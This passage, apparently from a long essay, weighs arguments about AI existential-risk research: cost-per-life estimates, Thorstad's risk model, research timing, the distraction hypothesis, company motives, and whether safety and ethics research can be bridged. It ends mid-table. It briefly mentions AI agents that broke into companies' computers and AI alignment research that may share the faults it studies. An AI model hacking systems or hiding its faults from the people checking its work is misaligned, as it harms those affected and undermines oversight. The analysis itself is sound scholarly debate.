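An example from an earlier version of their paper shows how much counting future people lowers the cost per life saved. It assumes that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, and that a quadrillion (10^15) people are still to come. Each expected life saved then costs ten cents. If only the 8.2 billion people now alive count, it costs about $12,000, more than twice the figure for bed nets. *Against Longtermism*, a critical essay, emphasizes the assumptions in this example. The 0.001% is indeed only a supposition, and if the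 future population is large enough, the grants would look cost-effective for almost any assumed reduction in risk.

Many critics reject the moral premise. They think it is terrible to kill someone but no comparable loss if a happy person never comes to exist. Shulman and Thornley also object that the argument would require people today to accept extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk. They argue that no democratic government could adopt such a policy, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve nearly as much.

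Thorstad grants the moral premise and disputes the mathematics. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts from a model in which every century humanity survives has the same value *v* and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, because humanity probably won't last long. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999 such centuries.

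Now suppose we halve the risk for this century only. If it falls from 20% to 10%, our chance of surviving rises by 10 percentage points, and this century and those that follow are together worth 5*v*, so we gain 0.5*v*. If the risk falls from 2% to 1%, our chance rises by only 1 point, but that future is worth 50*v*, so we again gain 0.5*v*. Halving a higher risk improves our chance of survival more, but the future we might survive to see is worth less, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. People who think the world is very dangerous therefore can't use that belief to show that reducing the danger has astronomical value.

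They can escape this conclusion if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000*v*, and halving this century's risk gains 100*v* instead of 0.5*v*. Thorstad (2022) calls the idea that the danger is temporary the "time of perils" hypothesis and doubts it, saying in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that arguments for it that don't appeal to AI are too weak.

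The remaining reply is that a well-aligned superintelligence would protect humanity against the other dangers. This is coherent, but it makes the astronomical value of AI safety depend on further claims about what superintelligence could do. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to test more realistic patterns of risk. None of this affects the estimate of 410,000 lives, which left out future generations.

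### Can tiny probabilities justify anything?

Philosophers call a related problem "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. You don't believe it, but however small a chance you give it, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. If the case for work on superintelligence has the same structure, it could justify almost any expense.

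Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true, but what matters to a funder is the chance that the work prevents a disaster. If the risk is 5% and a programme removes a millionth of that risk, its chance of preventing a disaster is only one in 20 million.

A better answer to the objection is to count only people who are alive now. Their number limits the possible benefit, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving all of them is worth less than a hundredth of a life and justifies little sacrifice. If we count 10^24 future people, the same chance is worth a trillion lives. The objection is therefore serious for longtermist arguments, especially those that rely on the largest population estimates, but weak against the argument based on living people.

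### Will later researchers do it better?

In 1945 American physicists worried that the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated, correctly, that it would not. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a sceptical talk, says they could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. There is no comparable theory of machine minds, so researchers who work on superintelligence before it exists may solve a problem that the eventual system does not have.

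Ord uses the term "nearsightedness" for the difficulty of knowing far in advance which research will turn out to be useful. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may learn that the danger lay elsewhere, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy. In 2014, Ord estimated that the main risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, and he thought research on specific problems done then might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

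Ord still thought that some early work, such as finding out which problems matter, training people and attracting others to the field, could be worth ten times as much as later work. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of research in later decades. Money, skills and political influence are also useful whichever danger turns out to matter. He therefore recommended concentrating on this preparation first and on specialised research later, but doing some specialised research early to learn whether the risk is real and to earn academic respect.

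Owen Cotton-Barratt, then also at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found a reason to do more specific work straight away. If AI arrives late, many people will have time to work on its dangers, but if it arrives soon, only today's researchers can. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares the value of an extra unit of work aimed at human-level AI within 20 years with one aimed at AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He assumes that every doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success. An extra researcher therefore helps half as much when a problem will receive twice as much work. This gives

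value of early-AI work ÷ value of late-AI work = A × B × C

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues to estimate three ratios: how likely early AI is compared with late AI, how well today's work would fit early AI compared with late AI, and how many times more work the late problem will receive in total. The median estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying them gives 3.3, so by these estimates work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as work aimed at late AI, even though the colleagues thought early AI much less likely.

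He also tried the opposite assumption, that work done now attracts proportionally more work later. The ratio then fell to about 0.66, which favours preparing for late AI. The estimates were rough, and in the first model, multiplying the lowest answers gives 0.12 while multiplying the highest gives 153. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later model from the Center on Long-Term Risk, concludes that funders should probably be spending more now.

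The likelihoods look very different today. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives 2038 as his median date for AI that transforms the world, with a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. These figures imply a chance of at least 50% within 20 years and at most 40% between 20 and 70 years from now, so *A* is at least 1.25. If the other medians stay the same, Cotton-Barratt's first model gives a ratio of about 19 and his second about 3.8, so both favour preparing for early AI. The other medians have surely changed since 2015, partly because many more people now work on AI safety. But reversing the first result would require *C* to fall from 10 to about 0.5, meaning early AI would get about twice as much work in total as late AI, despite having far less time.

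### Could early work make things worse?

All the estimates so far assume that safety research reduces the risk, but it could also increase it. A method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which brings in money to build more powerful systems. Warnings about superintelligence can also attract people who want to build it, as Altman's enthusiasm for Bostrom's book suggests.

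Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of removing a thousandth of a 5% risk and a 40% chance of adding a thousandth. Its expected benefit is 82,000 lives, compared with 410,000 if it were certain to help. If the two chances were equal, the expected benefit would be zero, and if harm were more likely, the programme would lead to an expected loss of lives. Supporters can reply that companies would have found the commercially useful methods anyway, and that researchers can choose work that does little to make AI more powerful, such as testing it for dangerous behaviour. The possibility of harm is a reason to choose projects carefully, but it is hard to know in advance which results will be useful for building AI.

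Early warnings can also damage credibility. Ord expects some people to treat concern about AI as discredited if 2027 passes without a transformation, because so many of them took the title of the AI 2027 scenario as a firm prediction. In *The AI Debate Must Stay Grounded in Reality* (2017), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considered a similar worry, that talk of superintelligence might discredit work on the social effects of existing AI. He doubted that human-level AI would come soon, but he still wanted the people who worried about it to take part in the discussion, partly because some of the most surprising technical advances had come from researchers with very high hopes for AI.

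### If advanced AI is only years away

Ng's comparison assumed that superintelligence was centuries away, so it weakens most if the wait is short. Ord notes that before ChatGPT, people with "long timelines" typically saw no sign that AGI would arrive within thirty years. Many people now considered sceptics about timing expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years. Researchers in 2026 also have existing systems to study, including agents that have broken into other companies' computers. A superintelligence might differ from these agents in important ways, but it is no longer reasonable to say that nobody could work on the problem productively.

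If superintelligence is close, there is also less reason to worry that today's research will not fit the eventual system. Ord would expect much the same companies and technologies as today to be involved if AI transformed the world in 2028. Both could have changed a great deal by 2035, since language models of the present kind did not exist nine years before he wrote. A short wait also strengthens the argument based on people now living, because nearly all of them would still be alive to face the danger.

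Slow projects are still worth pursuing even if transformative AI may arrive soon. Ord gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book or research programme that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. He thinks that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting such projects, and that governments and universities do too little to prepare for an early arrival.

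Other objections to early work remain as strong, or become stronger, if superintelligence is close. If early work speeds up AI, there would be less time to repair the damage. It would also still be unclear whether a research programme would remove a thousandth of the risk or a millionth, and a tight deadline might make a millionth more likely.

A newer argument for waiting for better tools is that AI systems may soon do much of the research on alignment, so they might do in a few days what takes people a year today. But people would have to decide whether to trust the results, because the systems may have the same faults they are studying. Methods for checking this research have to exist before anyone relies on it, and AI is still bad at designing good tests.

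## Does the subject distract from present harms?

Andrew Ng thought it was too early to do useful work on superintelligence. Other critics argue that the subject does damage now by drawing attention away from people whom AI already hurts. The claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to AI's present harms is called the distraction hypothesis.

Testing whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms means asking how much attention those harms would have received without it. Wrongful arrests may get too little attention for some other cause. Even if concern about them has grown, it might have grown faster had nobody talked about extinction.

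"Attention" can also mean what the public worries about, what newspapers print, where research money and talented people go, or which laws pass. Talk of extinction could change some of these without changing the others. For example, voters might stay far more worried about deepfakes than about extinction while their government spends its limited time on extinction.

### The critics' case

The philosopher Luciano Floridi made an early version of the charge in 2015, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*. He had found believers in superintelligence funny until Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk joined them. He then decided that the belief was "irresponsibly distracting", a "rich-world preoccupation" of people who forget about famine, poverty, terrorism and environmental disasters. Most of these problems have little to do with AI, so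 his complaint is broader than the distraction hypothesis. It also relies on his view that concern about superintelligence is "laughable" because nobody had any idea how to build one, so it would not persuade someone who thinks the danger is real.

The argument became much more prominent in 2023. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading researchers and company heads signed it. The journal Nature responded in June with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

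Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the linguist Emily Bender listed many of today's risks in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. These risks include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. Hanna and Bender accuse corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to steer regulators towards "imaginary scenarios".

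Their article compared language models to Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toys, and denied that the models could reason. That denial is hard to maintain now that such models prove famous theorems, but the harms the article lists do not depend on how intelligent the models are. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a picture of the thief. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed not to arrest people based on a match alone.

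James O'Sullivan describes other harms in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema. He writes that Musk's AI company releases 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde into the air of Boxtown, a working-class and largely Black community in Memphis. He also describes hundreds of thousands of workers, mostly in poorer countries, who look at child abuse and sexual violence all day so that AI systems can learn to filter it out, and many of whom suffer psychological trauma. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, also counts data centres and the use of AI in war among the harms.

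Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers, gave the clearest account of how distraction might work, also in Noema, in 2023. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders can't give the same money to two causes. People also take cues from each other about what matters, so their attention tends to concentrate on the same issues. Richards and colleagues object to making research on existential risk a *global priority*, because a priority by definition goes ahead of other things, but they don't want the research to stop.

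Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres think limited attention is only part of the problem. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their paper. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, including transhumanism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that people who support building AGI use the language of "safety" to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative.

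The history of an idea is poor evidence of whether it is true or whether it distracts anyone. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of a paper by Gebru and Torres, includes their more practical objection that nobody has defined what an AGI is for. Engineers can test a bridge against the traffic it will carry, but a system that is supposed to do everything is much harder to test.

### Three experiments on public concern

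The best test of the hypothesis concerns public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

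Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups in topic but not in tone.

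Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how capable AI was of causing each of them. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood within the next ten years and impact if the harm occurred. In Study 3, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

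In every group in Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harm means the end of humanity. This suggests that many people did not take the question literally.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The distraction hypothesis predicts that the same headlines would lower ratings of immediate harms. The table shows those ratings.

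| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

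A p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 seriously. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. With one test for each, three or four would have p-values below 0.05 by luck even if no headline affected anyone, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values upwards.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly more than chance. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate harms in Study 2. The hypothesis predicts such a fall, but this one narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. The plausible range in Study 3 is from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a true effect as large as Study 2's is unlikely. The simple average of the two results is a fall of roughly 0.15 on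 a ten-point scale, which would be small even if real.

So reading about extinction for a few minutes doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but the experiments can't show what years of such headlines do. The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the existential-risk group also can't show what happens when a newspaper prints a story about extinction instead of one about bias.

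The experiments provide even less evidence about budgets and laws. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a foundation cannot spend the same money on both, and a parliamentary committee has limited time for bills. Few people make these decisions, and they may also listen to advisers more than to the public.

### Press and online attention

The warnings of spring 2023 offer a rough natural test because interest in existential risk rose suddenly. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the warnings than in the months between ChatGPT's release and then, although searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell. Several prominent critics of the warnings, including Bender and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, also gained Twitter followers faster than before. Journalists who write about a warning often want someone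 to disagree with it, which may have helped these critics.

Interest in all AI topics was rising at the time, so these increases don't rule out distraction. After adjusting for general interest in AI, periods with more searches about existential risk had slightly fewer for copyright and AI ethics, and slightly more for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. For most topics the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, and even these small differences could have another cause.

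None of this measures press coverage directly. That would take a count of stories before and after, and preferably a record of which stories editors dropped to make room. Until someone does this, the claim that stories about extinction crowd other harms out of the news is plausible but unproven.

### Money and researchers

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. O'Sullivan argues that such money shapes what universities study, and that young researchers turn to superintelligence instead of present harms because they see funding and prestige there.

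Groups that work on present harms have much smaller budgets, but their grants did not shrink after the warnings. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's annual support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, but did not say over how many years.

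The $336 million would be evidence of distraction if much of it would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. That seems unlikely, because Open Philanthropy grew out of the effective altruism movement and would probably have spent more on its other causes, such as pandemics and global health, if it had never heard of superintelligence.

Research on superintelligence more plausibly diverts people than money from work on present harms. A doctoral student in machine learning who joins an alignment team might well have worked on fairness or privacy instead, and the number of such students is limited. O'Sullivan gives no figures for how often this happens. Loi and colleagues also suspect diversion within AI companies, where existential risk may take up safety budgets that could go to problems such as chatbots that emotionally manipulate users.

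Loi and colleagues have a deeper objection to funders who count future generations. They argue that, for these funders, even a small chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive today, and human rights don't enter the calculation. They conclude that one framework "is designed to override the other". This objection, like Pascal's mugging, is much weaker against people who count only the living.

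### Laws on present and future risks

O'Sullivan argues that "political energy clusters around future, speculative systems". His American example is President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order covered discrimination, privacy, fraud and workers' rights, but O'Sullivan points out that its strongest requirements applied to companies training very large models, which had to share technical information with the government.

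His description is fair, but the order was also one of the most extensive steps any American president had taken against AI's present harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, ending both kinds of protection for reasons other than worry about extinction.

Britain is a better example for the critics. At the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk covered topics related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The government said that existing processes were better suited to addressing bias and discrimination. It had also set up a taskforce on extreme risks, which later became the AI Security Institute. When the institute took that name in 2025, the government announced that the institute would not focus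 on bias. In this case a public body did choose one set of risks over another, though its stated priorities were security and crime, not only extinction.

In the European Union, the critics' argument concerns the AI Act, which bans some present uses of AI and regulates others, such as software that screens job applicants. Kayser-Bril (2026) notes in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in September 2023. A few seconds later, she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had agreed to in the United States. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

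The timing suggests, but doesn't show, that the warnings caused the weakening. Much of the fight late that year was over binding rules for the most capable general models. People worried about extreme risks wanted those rules, while France, Germany and Italy resisted them because they feared for their own AI companies. When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, it too was mainly concerned with the burden on business. The desire to compete explains both episodes better than fear of superintelligence does.

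American legislators have also acted on present harms since the warnings. In May 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. That autumn California passed one law on catastrophic risks from the largest models and another requiring companion chatbots to have safeguards for users who express suicidal thoughts. The legislature evidently had time for both, though it might have passed a stronger chatbot law if it had not also been working on catastrophic risks.

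Influence on staff is harder to see in the text of a law. Loi and colleagues report that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the movement had access, but not that its access led anyone to drop a provision on present harms.

A law that serves one cause can also hurt the other. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on publishing AI models. These might keep a dangerous system out of the wrong hands, but they would also make it harder for outsiders to examine models for bias and protect large companies from competition. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes a similar complaint from a libertarian perspective, arguing that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more consolidated.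 This conflict is a more serious problem than a shortage of attention, because giving both subjects more time would not remove it.

### Price's reply to Nature

Huw Price wrote his paper on risk, which makes a comparison to the space shuttle *Challenger*, largely in response to *Nature*'s editorial. The editorial called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and compared it to a magician's sleight of hand. Price thinks it was close to reckless for a leading scientific journal to be so dismissive, because some of the field's best-known scientists had raised the concern and *Nature* had no comparable expertise on the other side.

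Price argues that wrongly dismissing a threat is worse than wrongly warning of one. He gives the example of emergency rooms, which treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack to avoid sending home one who is. He suggests commercial aviation as a very crude standard for AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in ten million per flight. He thinks a threat to the whole species should be at least that improbable before anyone sets it aside.

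He also asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. He accepts that time and money are limited, but concludes that this favours a joint approach, partly because today's decisions about AI may restrict later choices. He thinks the quarrel between the two camps has itself been an unnecessary distraction.

This is a good answer to Nature's tone and to the suggestion that people should stop talking about the subject, but it doesn't refute the distraction hypothesis. A danger can be worth discussing and the discussion can still take time from other problems.

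### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Many critics suspect that AI companies want the distraction. Kayser-Bril compares them with the tobacco industry, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies do the opposite and flood the debate with possible future harms. This makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made. He finds it telling that Musk signed a call for a moratorium in March 2023 and did not follow it. But he doubts that executives secretly planned this together, and thinks it more likely that they noticed how well talk of future harms worked.

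The most specific version of the charge is regulatory capture, in which companies obtain rules that serve them at the public's expense. In 2023 Sam Altman suggested that the government license those it trusted to train AI models. Emad Mostaque, who then ran the smaller company Stability AI, said that licences "are a kinda moat", according to The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all*. A licence requires lawyers and tests that a big company can afford but a start-up may not.

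In October 2026, Alexander called all of these theories clearly false. He cited the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents were mostly academics, and people who gave up money to issue warnings. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably losing millions of dollars in shares, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked $2 million by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Yann LeCun, by contrast, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

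Alexander's best evidence is about dates. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the danger of superintelligence in October 2013. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said publicly that he hoped competing developers could cooperate on safety. That year he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid an arms race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

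This evidence makes it very hard to believe that Amodei invented the danger to sell a product. It shows much less about how companies use the warnings now, and the story about Brockman suggests that commercial motives were strong at OpenAI from early on. People can sincerely believe a warning that is also good for their business, and a company that believes it can still ask for licences that would keep competitors out.

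We have to judge whether capture is happening by the rules that companies support and oppose. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would have burdened the largest companies and spared most start-ups, so a company using safety to keep out competitors had little to gain from it. Their opposition better fits Kayser-Bril's account, in which companies talk about distant dangers and prefer voluntary rules. It also fits the simpler explanation that companies dislike regulation, whatever their leaders believe.

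Judd Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, applied a similar test to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. He found the proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. Two months later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. That is a real sacrifice for a company in a race, so Legum's second point no longer holds, but six weeks is short given the size of the danger Amodei describes.

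Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, still describes extinction by AI as a story imposed by the industry. David Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, is more careful. He thinks the company insiders who issue warnings are sincere, but he sees no reason for the rest of us to believe them. He writes that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. If so, their warnings are not fully independent of one another.

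It is reasonable to give less weight to warnings from company staff because some of them have shared friends and reading lists for years. This objection is weaker against the AI Impacts survey, which did not select people for any connection with the movement. A bad motive also would not make a warning false. Tobacco executives had a strong motive to deny that cigarettes caused cancer, but the medical evidence proved them wrong, not their motive.

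## Can one research programme serve both concerns?

Work on present harms and work on superintelligence compete for some of the same researchers. That would matter less if one project could help with both, but the usual labels, "near-term" and "long-term", make it harder to see whether a project can do this.

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls the two sides presentists and futurists. Presentists want attention to go to existing and near-future AI, while futurists want to focus on AI that could transform the world. Baum traces the presentist view to the period after early predictions about AI failed, when researchers grew wary and most turned to narrow problems. Many futurists start from the longtermist idea that future lives count as much as present ones. Baum finds it ironic that the same principle of equality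 leads some people to fight racial bias and others to set that problem aside.

Baum suggests dividing AI researchers differently, into "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who build it because it is interesting. Societalists concerned with present-day AI and those concerned with superintelligence could then work together to persuade their colleagues to care about AI's effects. This is sensible advice for building a coalition, but it leaves open what the coalition should study. Baum accepts that societalists would still disagree about which effects matter most, which is what most of the original dispute was about.

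Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) go further and call the split a mistake. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, they argue that today's policies, research directions and collaborations could strongly affect what happens later, so people worried about superintelligence should follow them closely. People worried about present harms could use the other side's forecasting and plans for unlikely events.

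### What the two labels hide

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers use the labels for at least four different things:

- **Capabilities:** whether the research is about existing AI or much more advanced AI.
- **Impacts:** whether it looks at immediate effects or effects far in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether the problem is well understood or speculative.
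- **Extremity:** whether it covers harms of every size or concentrates on the very largest.

Each is a matter of degree, and a research question can be "near-term" on one and "long-term" on another. The table shows roughly where three real questions fall.

| Question | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does face-analysis software make more mistakes with darker-skinned women? | Existing | Immediate | High | Serious for those affected |
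| How will AI that depends on personal data change expectations of privacy? | Existing | Over decades | Low | Possibly whole societies |
| How can people supervise AI whose work they cannot check? | Partly existing, mostly more advanced | From the next few years onwards | Low | Up to human extinction |

Only the first question clearly fits a label. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru answered it in 2018 by testing three commercial programs, which misidentified the sex of darker-skinned women in up to 34.7% of cases and of lighter-skinned men in at most 0.8%.

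The question about privacy concerns both existing technology and distant effects, so neither camp has much reason to take it up. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such questions for this reason. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* gives another example. Biased algorithms, job losses and the growing power of technology companies are visible today, but together they could lock in extreme inequality for a very long time.

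The question about supervision was clearly "long-term" when Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote. It is still speculative, with extreme stakes, but no longer distant, because AI systems already produce proofs and programs that few people can follow.

People who agree about timing can still disagree about what to work on, because they weigh certainty and the extremity of outcomes differently. A researcher who wants to be sure of doing some good will choose a problem that is already visible, while one who wants to prevent the worst outcomes has to accept more speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone think this tension may be the main division between the two communities, and better labels will not remove it.

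### Could present harms add up to a catastrophe?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects the two concerns more directly in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Kasirzadeh calls the familiar scenario "decisive", because a superintelligence causes the catastrophe in one overwhelming event. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

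Her example takes place in 2040 and involves no superintelligence. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake images and recordings have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news cannot agree on what is happening, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

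An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the same connected world also developed vaccines within a year and recovered. A second objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would interact. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity realistic and calls for monitoring that would detect when society was near a critical threshold. That is a reasonable proposal, but she doesn't say where the thresholds are, and without knowing that, it is hard to tell an accumulating catastrophe from a series of ordinary problems.

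The accumulative view gives people who care only about existential risk a reason to study surveillance or disinformation, but less reason to study harms that don't spread. A wrongful arrest is a grave injustice to one person whether or not it makes civilisation more fragile, but a programme that ranked harms by their contribution to collapse would probably rank it low.

### How separate are the researchers?

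Two studies of the research literature seem to disagree about how far apart the fields are. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases of academic papers for work on AI that also used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, and another 117 by following the references of 11 influential ones. They read these and kept 383, discarding those that were off the subject or too narrow.

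Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, as when a program misclassifies a slightly blurred picture. Others included attacks on AI systems, poor monitoring, and unsafe experimentation by systems that learn through trial and error. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which includes the few papers on malevolent or superintelligent AI. They conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, like that in aviation, and that people are wrong to associate it mainly with existential risk.

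The search terms explain part of this result. Engineers have long used "robust" for any method that tolerates bad data, so the search was bound to find many papers by people who had never thought about superintelligence. The search also left out online forums, where much of the work on superintelligence appears, and ended on 1 November 2023. The review shows that "AI safety" covers a lot of practical engineering, but it doesn't show that the engineers work with the people worried about extinction.

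Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and narrowed these to 6,442 using lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then a check by a language model. They labelled a paper "pure" if it matched only one of the lists, and labelled authors the same way, based on their papers. About 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same group.

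Some of that separation follows from the method. An author counts as purely safety only if all of their papers are classified as safety, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. This weakens the finding that a few people connect the fields, because a small number of prolific people connect most academic networks.

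Their other numbers suggest that the two fields are divided, although many researchers work in both and seldom combine them in one paper. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record, but only 9.5% of the papers were mixed.

### How much AI research is about safety?

The share of AI research that concerns safety depends on which papers one counts and how broadly one defines safety.

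ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses a very broad definition of safety and covers all AI research. It counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of the total. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) uses a much narrower definition, centred on misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a LessWrong post, takes a similar approach to three of the largest machine-learning conferences. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts papers on safety and reliability within a collection about generative AI.

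| Count | Papers covered | Share on safety |
|---|---|---|
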